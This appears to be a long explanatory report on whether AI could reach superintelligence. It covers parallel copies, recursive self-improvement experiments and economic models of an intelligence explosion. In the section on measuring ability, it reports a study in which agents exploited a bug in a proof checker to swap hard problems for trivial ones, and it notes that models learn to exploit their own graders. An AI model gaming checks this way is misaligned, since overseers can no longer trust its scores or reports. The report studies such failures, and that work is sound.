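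Some work cannot be divided because each step depends on the one before. Trammell gives the example of doubling a robot factory's productivity. However many engineers join the project, they will not finish in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. Suppose that a tenth of the ten-year project in DeepMind's contest consists of experiments that have to run one after another at a fixed speed. The project would then take at least a year, whether 20 million copies worked on it or 20 billion, so the copies could never beat the human group by more than the factor of ten that DeepMind suggests. Faster copies would shorten the thinking, but not the experiments.

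Researchers also have to coordinate to avoid repeating each other's work, learn from each other's results and decide which directions deserve more effort. Copies of an AI can do this more easily because they start with the same knowledge and can exchange code and experimental records without years of training. Trammell therefore thinks that switching from human to machine researchers could produce a large one-time jump in how many can usefully work together. That number would still have a limit, and raising the limit would take research.

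The similarity that makes copies easy to coordinate also makes them likely to miss the same things. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Suppose a problem requires an unusual idea, and each researcher has a one-in-a-million chance of thinking of it. Among 20 million independent researchers, about 20 would succeed on average. If 20 million copies thought exactly the same way, their combined chance would still be one in a million. Real copies would fall somewhere in between, since different instructions and experiences lead them to different ideas.

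Trammell expects that AI teams could eventually be more diverse than human ones, because neural networks are much easier to alter than brains. At present they are much less diverse. According to Genewein and colleagues, specialised AI systems are often just the same general model given different instructions, and groups often gain more from working in parallel than from dividing up expertise. They consider it an open question whether a group of near-identical systems can be much more intelligent than its members.

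A larger crowd can make up for each member's small chance of finding an idea, but even a diverse crowd would fail if the idea was beyond all of its members. Chan and colleagues accept that an extremely large number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius. Vinge similarly questioned whether a dog's mind running at very high speed would ever arrive at a human insight.

Many copies of an AI system working together also cannot try every possibility. Trammell considers an AI model with ten trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour. Even if each parameter could take only two values, there would be 2 to the power of ten trillion possible models, far too many to store, let alone test. Genewein and colleagues note that brute-force search fails even in chess, where programs improved by getting better at choosing which moves to examine. That kind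 of judgement depends on the quality of the individual system, so adding copies does not improve it.

The outcome therefore probably depends on the task. The search for security flaws in a large program can be split among many copies, and a successful attack proves that a flaw is real, so enough competent copies could do the work of a superintelligence. They are much less likely to do so in developing a new physical theory. A crowd of AGIs could thus outperform human organisations at a large share of the world's intellectual work without meeting the DeepMind definition. Whether it met Bostrom's definition would depend on whether it counted as a single intellect. Copies that constantly pooled what they learned would have a stronger claim to be one than the scientific community, which Bostrom ruled out.

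Experiments could narrow the disagreement. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and observing when additional agents start to duplicate work. He says researchers have barely studied the question.

### How wide the human range is

If copies are not enough, the individual systems have to get better. How long that takes depends partly on how much separates an ordinary person from an exceptional one. In *My Childhood Role Model*, Yudkowsky (2008) argued that the difference is tiny. In everyday life, he wrote, the scale of intelligence seems to run from the village idiot to Einstein. On the scale he thought relevant to AI, a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein are all near the low end, and the scale extends far above them.

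Bostrom has argued that AI would pass through the human range so quickly that AGI would hardly exist as a separate stage. His reason is that all human brains are nearly identical compared with the brains of other animals or with other possible minds. If the brains of less and more intelligent people differ so little, it should take little engineering to raise a machine from the abilities of the former to those of the latter.

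*The range of human intelligence*, by AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, argues that the range is wide. Its evidence includes differences among people who were already good enough to work in a laboratory or enter a mathematics competition. In a 1957 study, the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive. In a mathematics competition for university students, a third of the entrants scored zero and one scored 100.

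AI Impacts also doubts that similar brains imply similar abilities. Fast and slow runners have bodies of nearly the same design, yet the fastest run a mile in about a quarter of the time a mediocre runner takes. Some of the variation in intelligence may come from harmful mutations. Breaking a random part often makes a machine worse, but that doesn't show the machine was easy to design or would be easy to improve, so AI Impacts warns against drawing strong conclusions in either direction from human variation.

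The history of AI is a more direct test because it shows how long machines took to cross the human range in particular tasks. The best-documented case is chess, in AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020). The other figures in the table come from two companion studies, *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) and *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (2020), and from summaries that AI Impacts (2020) published in the same month. StarCraft is a strategy video game, and ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs.

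| Task | Range crossed | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner to superhuman | about 49 years |
| Go | Beginner to superhuman | over 30 years |
| English draughts | Beginner to superhuman | over 30 years |
| StarCraft | Beginner to high professional | about 21 years |
| ImageNet classification | Untrained to trained human | 3 years |

Chess uses Elo ratings, which are based on results between players. In 1957 the first complete chess program probably had a rating of about 800, typical of a human beginner, though AI Impacts could not find the original source for that figure. In 2006 the program Rybka reached 2902, higher than any human, and by July 2020 the best program had reached 3558. Programs therefore gained about 43 points a year while crossing the human range and about 47 afterward. Nothing suggests that progress sped up or slowed down at the level of the best human player.

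Progress in Go was less even. According to Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017), Go programs took twenty years to get from losing to children, even with a large handicap, to beating the best players in the world. The last part, from never having won a professional game to defeating the champion Lee Sedol, took about six months.

AlphaZero seems to support Yudkowsky. DeepMind gave this 2017 system the rules of chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, and it reached superhuman level in each by playing against itself. A neural network suggested moves, and a search through possible continuations improved on them. Training then taught the network to suggest the improved moves without searching, so the next search started from better suggestions. A closely related system for Go, AlphaGo Zero, needed only days to surpass the versions of AlphaGo that had beaten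 the best human players, according to Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?*.

A forum post, *How Broad is the Human Cognitive Spectrum?*, objects to measuring the time taken to cross the human range from the start of AlphaZero's training, because earlier programs had reached a weak human level in chess and Go decades before. The objection is sound if the question is how long a field of research takes to cross that range. But AlphaZero shows that the crossing can be very quick once researchers have found the right method.

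Either timescale could apply to AGI. If developers reach it through many small improvements, AI systems could spend years between the level of an ordinary person and that of the best experts. If a new method allowed a system to learn general skills as AlphaZero learned Go, a training run could begin below human level and end far above it, and developers might never release an AGI with only human-level ability. But for most human work, such a method would lack the reliable feedback that AlphaZero got from playing millions of games with fixed rules and a clear winner.

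The historical figures may also be a poor guide to systems with general abilities. AI Impacts' *The slow traversal of ‘human-level’* suggests that many separate skills, each improving gradually, would probably not add up to a sudden rise in general ability. It also notes that progress in chess and Go may have come mostly from faster hardware, whereas progress in general AI might come from better algorithms. Recent systems have improved much faster than chess programs did. Chan and colleagues report that in 2023 the best AI systems could complete only AI research tasks that take human experts seconds, and that they now complete tasks that take experts hours to days, though a task's length is not the same as the level of skill it needs.

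### Human level as a band

Current AI systems are too uneven for Yudkowsky's line, which places each mind at a single point. OpenAI's systems have generated hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch, and AI has translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. Yet Chan and colleagues point out that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced human researchers can complete in hours or days.

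For systems with uneven abilities, human level is a range. A system enters it when it overtakes people at the first important ability and leaves it when it overtakes them at the last. Scientific American argues that this unevenness could make the final step short. Leading models already have far more knowledge and working memory than any person, but they lack flexible reasoning that carries over from one field to another. A model that gained this ability would be well above human level in almost every other ability.

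The argument is plausible for AGI but weaker for superintelligence, because an AGI can be poor at some tasks, while a superintelligence can be poor at virtually none. Suppose that AI passes the median person in mathematics this year, in programming in two years, in managing long projects in six and in learning an unfamiliar job in twelve. It might count as an AGI in six years, when its mathematics could already be far beyond any human's, but it could not be a superintelligence for at least another six. So uneven progress makes the first AGI more impressive but doesn't necessarily bring superintelligence closer.

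Copying a system does not remove a weakness of this kind. All 20 million copies would have the same gap, whereas a company whose engineers write badly can hire a writer. People could fill the gap by working alongside the copies, and the combined group might be extremely capable. Genewein and colleagues consider a stricter definition of superintelligence, under which a system qualifies only if adding a large number of humans would make virtually no difference to its performance. They reject this definition for their own purposes, partly because it could set the bar much higher. Even a system with billions of copies would not meet it as long as people remained clearly better at something that mattered.

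## How AI systems would build their successors

Running more copies of a system cannot remove a weakness that they all share, so fixing it requires building a better system. AI developers do this through a repeated cycle of research, engineering, training and testing. In recursive self-improvement, each new model does some of the work in the next cycle, and under full automation of AI R&D, it would do all of the work.

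### One pass round the loop

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop hosted by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, divides AI R&D into two kinds of job. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, interpret unexpected results and decide which ideas deserve computing power. Research engineers write the code, keep experiments from crashing, fix bugs and build datasets. AI systems currently seem most useful for engineering.

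Suppose a company wants its next language model to be better at finding faults in large programs. The work starts with a research question, which might be whether models would learn more from a record of how programmers tracked down each fault than from the repair alone. AI can suggest many such ideas, but people mostly decide which ones to pursue. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an account of how the company uses its Claude models, describes humans as still having an advantage in this kind of judgement, which includes deciding which problems matter, which results to trust and when an approach has reached a dead end.

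Next, an AI agent can write the code for an experiment from a description of the goal, and an engineer then reviews the result. The team tries the idea on small models first because they are cheap to train. One model learns from finished repairs and another from the full records, and the team compares them. Joe Spisak, a researcher at Reflection AI, says in Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* that leading systems can increasingly take a rough idea, test it on a toy model and plan the full-scale version. A human still has to judge whether a result from a small model is likely to hold for a large one.

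If the idea looks promising, the company needs more data and training environments. An environment is a set of tasks with automatic scoring, such as a faulty program and the tests a repaired version must pass. An employee of a leading AI company told the Georgetown workshop that he was using internal AI tools to generate about a thousand environments, far more than he could have made by himself. Models also filter training data and grade answers. People decide what the scoring should reward, and they obtain material that computers can't access, for example by negotiating with the owner of an undigitised collection of scientific papers.

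The large training run combines this idea with many others and can take three months or more. People decide which changes to include and commit the computing power. AI can monitor the run and diagnose faults. When a routine upgrade at Anthropic began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, Claude traced the problem to one obscure debugging setting in about two hours. The company says the diagnosis would normally have taken two to three days.

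The company then evaluates the new model. AI systems can write test questions, run the tests and grade the answers, while people decide what the model must achieve and safety teams look for harmful behaviour. Finally, the company gives the model to its own researchers, often before releasing it to the public, and they can switch their research agents from the old model to the new one. In this example, the new model is better at finding faults, including those in the code that will train its successor.

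That improvement would speed up the coding and the training run, but not the choice of research question. One could object that this choice matters most, but Anthropic argues that ideas as important as the Transformer, the neural network design behind current language models, arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If so, the loop could make a lot of progress through engineering alone, although people would still set its direction.

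### Software and hardware loops

The pass described above changes only software. AI could also help improve the chips it runs on, by designing better ones or by improving the factories that make them. A better design can help AI research only after a manufacturer has made the chips and a data centre has installed them. Improving production takes longer still, because engineers first have to build and test new machinery.

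Chan and colleagues therefore expect the fastest feedback to come from software. Developers can use a better AI system for research almost immediately, while hardware improvements usually depend on years of manufacturing and construction. Suppose a new generation of chips takes three years and doubles computing speed, while a round of software improvements takes one month and makes AI research 3% more productive. After three years, 36 rounds of software improvements would have raised productivity to about 2.9 times its starting level, with each round benefiting from the ones before it. This comparison assumes that software improvements do not become harder to find, which is doubtful.

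Improvement loops that include physical trials can work, but they are hard to speed up. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) describes a project by Ng and colleagues in which a coding agent, under human supervision, revised the control policy of an endoscopic robot. Over four generations, successful insertions in laboratory trials rose from 2 out of 21 to 17 out of 21. Trials on an artificial model of the body also ruled out an insertion strategy that the earlier data had supported, which the developers could not have done by analysing that data faster.

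### Three kinds of recursive improvement

Genewein and colleagues distinguish three ways for AI to improve AI, and compare them with genetic evolution, culture and cooperation, which made humans more capable.

*Changes to designs and code* correspond to genetic evolution. They determine what a system could learn with ideal data and how efficiently it uses computing power. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, makes such changes by using language models to propose new versions of a program and keeping those that score best on an automatic test. Hindustan Times reports that AlphaEvolve found a way to spread work across Google's data centres that saved 0.7% of the company's computing power worldwide. It also found faster ways to multiply matrices, the main calculation in neural networks, which sped up the training of Google's Gemini models by 1%. AlphaEvolve uses Gemini models, so it helped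 speed up the training of the kind of model it runs on. A 1% gain is too small to start an intelligence explosion by itself, but AI systems can revise code far more quickly than evolution changes genes.

*Accumulated data and knowledge* correspond to culture. A proof, a software tool or a worked solution saves effort for every system that uses it later. AlphaZero, for example, improved by learning from its own games while its design stayed the same. Similarly, a developer can let a language model work on a problem for a long time, then train a successor to give the good answers directly.

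*Division of labour* corresponds to human cooperation. Einstein could not have developed general relativity if he had spent his days growing food, even with the same books. For AI, specialisation could save computing power, which can then be used to run more agents. Suppose a group runs 100 copies of a model, with 60 doing research and 40 only fixing bugs. If a specialised model can fix the bugs with a tenth of the computing power, replacing the 40 copies frees enough to run 36 more researchers, for a total of 96. The process is recursive if the larger group then develops more specialised models.

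An experiment published by Anthropic shows agents cooperating, though without this kind of growth. A group of Claude agents worked on the open AI safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared their findings. Two human researchers had a week to close the gap between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance when it learned from correct answers, and they closed about 23% of it. The agents closed 97% in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

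### Gödel machines and the move from proof to testing

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a very cautious but impractical design for a self-improving system. It is a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that searches for rewrites. Before making a change, it must prove mathematically that the change would increase its expected utility, a measure of how well it is likely to achieve its goals. If its assumptions about itself and the world are correct, it never makes a change that lowers its expected utility.

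A machine that rewrites its own code only when it can prove the change is useful would need a complete description of itself. It might also have to reject some useful rewrites because they have no proof, since the logician Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic contains true statements it cannot prove. A more ordinary obstacle is that nobody knows how to derive from axioms whether a new training method will produce a better AI programmer, which depends on the data, the neural network and the programs people want.

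These limits apply to *provable* self-improvement. Human engineers rely on tests instead of proving that a new model will be better before they build it, and an AI system could do the same. Proof may still be useful for small, critical components. Genewein and colleagues suggest that agents could repair such components with less risk of breaking them by using verified program synthesis, which produces code and a proof that the code meets a specification.

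*Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) replaces proof with testing. It starts with a coding agent, which combines a language model with a program that directs the model's work. The agent modifies its own program to create new agents, and the system keeps an archive of them instead of only the current best. An agent with a mediocre score can therefore become the ancestor of a very good one. The agent cannot change how the system maintains the archive or chooses parents. The later Huxley-Gödel Machine, according to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), guides its search by the productivity of an agent's whole line of descendants. In Hyperagents, another later design, which *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes, the system can modify the procedure it uses to make modifications.

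### What small loops have achieved

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI's research team, set an AI agent called Autoresearch to speed up the training of Nanochat, a small chatbot about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019. Karpathy had already cut the training time to just over two hours. Hindustan Times reports that the agent cut it to 1 hour 48 minutes in two days, and to 1 hour 39 minutes five days later. Among other changes, it chose better starting values and widened the span of text the model processes at once. Karpathy said none of the changes was particularly novel, but he had missed them.

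Autoresearch improved a chatbot, Nanochat, but this didn't improve its own ability to do research, because Nanochat is much too weak to run the agent. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, applied the same kind of search to a research agent's own code. Their system, AIDE², changes only the harness, which is the code that controls what a language model tries, remembers and checks.

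AIDE² has two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent receives a program and a way of scoring it, then edits the program until it has used up a fixed budget. It submits one version, which the system scores on data the agent has never seen. The agent's grade is the average of these scores across its tasks, which include training machine-learning models, solving combinatorial problems and improving other agents' harnesses. In the outer loop, another agent reads the research agent's earlier harnesses and their grades, and rewrites the best one. The rewrite becomes the new standard only if it gets a higher grade. Every version has the same budget, so a rewrite cannot get a higher grade by using more computing power.

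The main run lasted eight days and produced 99 rewrites, seven of which AIDE² accepted. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, surpassing the 0.749 achieved by a research agent that the company's engineers had developed over two years. In two further runs, AIDE² accepted two and four rewrites.

Since grades vary by chance, the best of a hundred would probably look better than the first even if no rewrite had helped. Srikanth and colleagues therefore tested the agents on four benchmarks not used in the selection. The final agent matched or beat the human-built one on all four, including a weather-forecasting task unlike anything in the run. But progress was uneven, and an agent from step 47 beat the final agent on two of them.

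The rewrites mostly helped the agent use its budget better. The original agent always built on its highest-scoring solution and sent the language model a full history of its attempts. The final agent switches between five strategies and regularly applies a different one to its best solution, so it is less likely to get stuck. It also sends a short summary instead of the full history. This made typical prompts about 7 times shorter on one benchmark and 40 to 50 times shorter on the other three, leaving more of the budget for new attempts.

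The human-built agent ran the outer loop throughout this run, so each rewrite gave it better code to work on but did not make it better at rewriting. To find out whether the gains could feed back into the rewriting itself, Srikanth and colleagues ran what they call an ignition test. They put the step-47 agent in charge of the outer loop and compared it with the human-built agent, giving each three runs of 50 steps. The average final grades were 0.780 for the step-47 agent and 0.782 for the human-built one. The runs varied too much to show which was better, and further runs would have been too expensive.

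The ignition test matters more for an intelligence explosion than the rise in grades, because Chalmers's argument depends on better systems being better at creating systems. The experiment did not detect such an effect. It does show that AI can improve a research agent for days without human help, and that the improvements carry over to new tasks.

### Measuring ability above human level

A loop that relies on tests can improve only what the tests measure. Genewein and colleagues call this the evaluation problem. Nobody knows how to build a practical test of *general* ability that still works when a system surpasses people. AI systems already quickly reach top scores on new benchmarks, and people cannot easily grade work better than any they could produce. Without a reliable measure, a loop might stall or keep raising a score that no longer measures ability.

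An intense search for high scores also tends to find mistakes in the scoring. Genewein and colleagues discuss a case study in which Paglieri and colleagues asked a group of agents to prove increasingly difficult mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and others copied the trick. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott, but they had no power to stop the cheating. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) reports that models in self-grading loops also learn to exploit their own judgements.

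Private tests offer some protection. AIDE² selected its agents on data they had not seen, and its researchers measured how often the agents scored high on a programming task without a matching gain in real use. The rate fell from 55% for the first agent to 32% for the final one, compared with 39% for the human-built agent, although AIDE² had not selected for this. But stricter tests can also reject real improvements. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* describes a robotics system by Yu that accepts a new version only on strong evidence. In simulation, the system almost never accepted a version that wasn't a real improvement, but in the one lineage Yu measured, the versions it chose succeeded on about 50% to 54% of held-out trials, compared with 60% for the last version.

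Genewein and colleagues suggest testing AI systems above human level by having them set problems for one another or compete. Competition has worked in chess, where programs far stronger than any person are ranked by their games against each other. But it is unclear which set of contests would cover general ability. Real scientific progress would be a more convincing measure, but it gives feedback slowly.

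Skill at AI research may be easier to measure than general ability. Chan and colleagues point out that agents can make a change, observe the result and identify which changes speed up their own progress. This loop could therefore keep producing systems that are better at AI research after people could no longer measure the systems' other skills. Those systems would not necessarily be superintelligent, because they might be much weaker in areas that the tests did not cover.

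### Running out of training data

Language models have learned mainly from text that people wrote. According to Chan and colleagues, the supply of internet data is growing too slowly to support even the present rate of progress after 2028. Experts can write demonstrations for models to imitate, but they may have little to show a system that is better than they are.

Training a model on its predecessor's writing can make the new model worse. Suppose one in a thousand of the predecessor's training texts mentions a rare disease. If the predecessor is equally likely to mention the disease in each text it writes, there is about a 37% chance that 1,000 of its texts will all omit it. A successor trained only on those texts would then learn nothing about the disease and could not pass the information on. Over many generations, more and more rare information would disappear from the data.

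Training on model outputs doesn't have to reduce quality if something can separate the good outputs from the bad. Suppose a model solves a hard programming problem in one out of five attempts. In ten independent attempts, it has about an 89% chance of solving it at least once. If one of the attempts is correct, an automatic test can find it, and the developer can train the next model on it. Because the selected solutions are better than the first model's usual work, the next model can succeed more often on the first attempt and move on to harder problems.

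Simulations are another source of data. DeepMind trained its Adaptive Agent on a very large set of automatically generated tasks, so more computing power could provide more experience. However, a simulation cannot teach facts about the world that its designers left out. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* finds that self-training works in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers, but degrades in fields without such checks. For subjects such as biology, feedback may have to come from slow and expensive experiments. A shortage of text therefore seems unlikely to stop progress in AI R&D, but it could leave the resulting systems weaker in fields without quick, reliable feedback.

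### Forming new concepts

A more fundamental objection is that a model trained on human writing may be limited to the human concepts in it. Alexander Lerchner, a DeepMind researcher who co-wrote *From AGI to ASI*, calls this the abstraction barrier. He argues that computation alone cannot discover fundamentally new concepts, because an experiencing agent has to connect symbols with physical reality. If he is right, an AI system might combine existing concepts with superhuman speed and memory but never form one as new as "force" was in Newton's time.

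To illustrate the idea, Genewein and colleagues imagine a modern model trained on as much text as today's models, but only on science written before Newton. They think it very unlikely that the model could reason its way to general relativity without calculus, universal gravitation or electromagnetism.

That is probably true, but no person could have done it by reading in a seventeenth-century library either. The discovery took more than two centuries of mathematics, observation and better instruments. The thought experiment compares one model with only text to a scientific civilisation, so it cannot show that AI systems with access to experiments would fail. Researchers could test a smaller version by training a model on writing from before a certain date and checking whether it reaches an idea that people had soon afterwards.

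AlphaEvolve and an earlier DeepMind system, FunSearch, have found new algorithms and mathematical constructions, which is some evidence that AI can go beyond its training data. But people had already defined the problems these systems solved, so the discoveries don't settle whether AI can form new concepts as fundamental as those of Newton or Einstein.

Many useful changes to AI systems don't require such concepts. Autoresearch and AIDE² both made progress by improving familiar techniques. The barrier might therefore appear only once those techniques yielded little further improvement and progress required a different kind of AI. Genewein and colleagues suggest that systems could overcome it by learning directly from sensor data and interacting with the physical world. New concepts about that world would still need physical tests, so the parts of the loop that depended on those concepts could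 advance no faster than experimental science.

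## Whether AI research by AI speeds up or fades

When AI does AI research, better software lets the same computers run more AI researchers, which speeds up progress. But researchers find the easy improvements first, so each further improvement takes more work. Economists have a standard model for weighing these two effects against each other.

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, uses a toy example to show how the effects interact. Suppose one AGI writes one research paper a month, and the first two papers double the efficiency of the software. After two months, the same hardware can run two AGIs. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two AGIs need three months. If the one after that takes 18 papers, the four AGIs then running need four and a half months. Progress fades because each doubling requires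 three times as many papers as the last, while the number of AGIs only doubles.

Suppose the number of papers rises by only half each time, from two to three to four and a half. The doublings take two months, then one and a half, then just over one, and the model reaches a mathematical singularity after eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress accelerates if the work needed for each doubling grows by less than a factor of two.

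### Jones's law

The general version comes from the economist Charles Jones, who in 1995 described how research produces new technology:

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

In AI R&D, A is software quality, which economists usually measure by efficiency, so doubling A halves the computing power needed for the same task. The left-hand side is the speed at which A rises. L is the amount of research labour, and δ is each researcher's productivity.

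The exponent λ accounts for researchers getting in each other's way, which Ord calls the "stepping-on-toes effect". If λ is 1, twice as many researchers achieve twice as much. If it is 0.6, they achieve only about 1.5 times as much, because they duplicate some work and spend time coordinating.

The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, which is called the "fishing-out effect". If β is zero, a 1% improvement always takes the same effort. If β is 0.4, each doubling of the software's quality lowers the percentage growth rate a fixed workforce can achieve by about 24%. With a fixed number of researchers and β above zero, the growth rate therefore keeps falling. Jones argued that technology had grown steadily because better technology supported a growing population, which supplied more researchers.

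AI could supply researchers much faster than population growth does. If AI does all the research, the amount of labour depends on how many copies the available computers can run:

L = C · A

C is the computing power devoted to the research. Substituting this into Jones's law gives

dA/dt = δ · C^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, or the pace of progress:

(dA/dt) / A = δ · C^λ · A^(λ−β)

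If computing power stays fixed, only the last factor changes. When λ is greater than β, the pace rises as the software improves, and when λ is smaller, the pace falls. When they are equal, the software improves at a steady exponential rate. Economists usually express the condition as a ratio, the returns to research effort:

r = λ / β

This is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, and progress accelerates when it is above 1.

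Ord uses r for a different quantity, the exponent 1+λ−β. Both equal 1 at the threshold but differ elsewhere. For example, when λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, the ratio is 1.5 and Ord's exponent is 1.2. Below, r always means the ratio.

The derivation assumes that AI does every task in AI R&D, which it does not yet do. It also doesn't treat computing power for experiments as a separate bottleneck, and it leaves out Ord's generation time, which is how long each pass round the loop takes.

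### Two illustrative cases

Suppose that when AI R&D becomes fully automated, software efficiency is growing at a continuous rate of 1.1 a year, which roughly triples it annually. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, give this as the recent rate for language models. The table shows efficiency as a multiple of its level at full automation, using values of λ and β chosen only for illustration.

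| Years after full automation | Accelerating (λ = 0.6, β = 0.4, r = 1.5) | Steady (λ = β, r = 1) | Fading (λ = 0.4, β = 0.5, r = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 18 | 9.0 | 7.3 |
| 3 | 220 | 27 | 17 |
| 4 | 40,000 | 81 | 38 |

If g is the pace, the growth equation gives dg/dt = (λ−β)g², so 1/g falls by λ−β each year, which determines the time needed to reach any given pace. In the accelerating case, the pace reaches ten times its starting value after 0.9 ÷ (0.2 × 1.1), or about 4.1 years. By then the software is 100,000 times as efficient as at the start, and the mathematical singularity is less than six months away. In the fading case, the pace halves in about nine years.

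The two cases are hard to tell apart at first. After a year their efficiency differs by a factor of only about 1.2, which is small compared with the uncertainty in measurements of software progress.

Progress can be fast even as it fades. In the fading case, the software is about 1,000 times as efficient as at the start by the time the pace has halved. Forethought gives a more dramatic example, in which r is 0.7 and the first doubling after full automation takes one month. Each later doubling takes 35% longer than the one before, yet efficiency still rises about thirtyfold in just under a year.

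In that example, the first doubling is quick because full automation also suddenly enlarges the workforce, which Forethought thinks might cut the doubling time from about six months to one or two. This jump is separate from r, which determines only whether progress speeds up or slows down afterwards. If the jump raised the starting pace fivefold, everything in the table would happen in a fifth of the time.

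Nobody expects efficiency to become infinite, but Ord argues that a hyperbolic curve can still describe a real process well over a large range, as an exponential curve describes the early growth of a population that later levels off. He also shows that acceleration does not require a mathematical singularity. Jones's law makes the speed of improvement proportional to a power of A. If the speed were proportional to A multiplied by its logarithm, growth would always outpace an exponential curve but would never reach infinity in finite time.

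### Estimating r from past progress

If the same law applies to people, human research provides evidence about r before full automation. Under Jones's law, when research effort and software quality both grow at steady rates, r equals the growth rate of quality divided by the growth rate of effort. If research effort doubles every twelve months and software efficiency doubles every eight, r is 1.5.

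Forethought collected estimates that Epoch AI had made in this way. The central estimates were 1.4 for computer vision (with a 90% range from 0.8 to 2.4), 1.6 for reinforcement learning (in which a system learns by trial and error), 1.1 for linear programming, and 3.5 for programs that solve a standard class of logic problems. The central estimate for chess was 0.8, which is below the threshold. Forethought considers the chess result less relevant to the most advanced AI than the one for computer vision, but the chess data are unusually good because Elo ratings give a history of performance instead of a single average rate.

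Ho and Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI, estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Chan and colleagues report that the central estimates were between 1.2 and 1.9. Language models had the highest estimate, with a 90% interval from 1.07 to 3.21. The intervals for the other two fields, 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, both include values well below 1.

Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting published papers in each field, which they consider a weak measure. For example, the Transformer uses residual connections, a technique that owes much to work in computer vision, so a count of papers on language misses some of the research behind it. They also had only an average rate of software improvement for each field, so they had to assume that progress had been constant.

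Chan and colleagues used these estimates to calculate how quickly progress might accelerate. Averaged over the three fields, λ was 1.40 and β was 1.01, so each doubling of software quality multiplies the pace of progress by about 1.31. The pace becomes ten times higher after 8.5 doublings, which would take about 17 months if the first doubling takes 4.5 months, as recent data suggest. A year of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. The calculation assumes that r stays at its estimated level and that no other bottleneck appears.

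This calculation uses a λ of 1.40, which means that twice as many researchers would achieve about 2.6 times as much. Duplicated work should make them achieve less than twice as much, and Ho and Whitfill call such values unrealistic. They say the data cannot determine λ and β separately, but hope their ratio, r, is more reliable. The ratio is enough to tell whether progress accelerates, but the speed depends on the difference between λ and β. If both were half as large, r would be unchanged, but the tenfold pace would take about twice as long to reach. The 17-month figure is therefore less certain than the estimates of r, which are already very uncertain.

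Ho and Whitfill also estimated r without counting papers. From 2022 to 2025, OpenAI's spending on computing grew at a continuous rate of about 1.3 a year and its staff at about 0.85. They gave computing two-thirds of the weight, based on its share of research spending, which put growth in research input at about 1.15 a year. Software efficiency grew at about 1.1, which implies an r of about 0.96, just below the threshold. The estimate leaves out research done outside OpenAI, which probably grew more slowly, so including it would raise r.

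All of these estimates come from a period when developers were rapidly adding computing power. Chan and colleagues point out that some apparent software improvements may have worked only because of the extra computing. The Transformer, for example, brings much larger gains in large training runs than in small ones. If computing power were growing slowly, r could be lower than estimated. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, such as better tools and further training on specific skills, and including those could raise r.

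Fixed computing power could also limit experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) studies this separate bottleneck with data from four AI laboratories. Ho and Whitfill consider one simple adjustment for it, which divides all their estimates of r by three and puts every central value below 1.

The model may not hold under full automation. Jones designed it for whole economies, in which the number of researchers and the level of productivity grow by a few percent a year, but an AI workforce might grow by several orders of magnitude in a few years. At the extreme, the model implies the absurd result that an unlimited number of researchers would make unlimited progress at once. A forecast of an intelligence explosion would need a measurement of the returns to research when growth is not steady, which *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*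 (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists among the tasks that remain.

The estimates make acceleration after full automation plausible, but they provide less independent support than their number suggests, because Forethought and Chan and colleagues both rely on Epoch AI's estimates and therefore on similar data and assumptions. Forethought's later study, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), gives a probability of about 60% that a software intelligence explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one. That would be extraordinary, but the low end of that range, just over three times the normal pace, is well short of a sustained tenfold pace.

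### Feedback from the rest of the economy

The model so far includes only software, but better software also speeds up other research, some of which improves software in turn. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes these connections in a model where research in one sector can make research in others more productive. This model also has an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research.

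Growth becomes explosive if the two kinds of feedback together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. Software progress that would fade by itself could accelerate if it also led to better chips, which would run more AI researchers. Similarly, neither of the two laboratories in Burtsev's model could sustain the process without the other.

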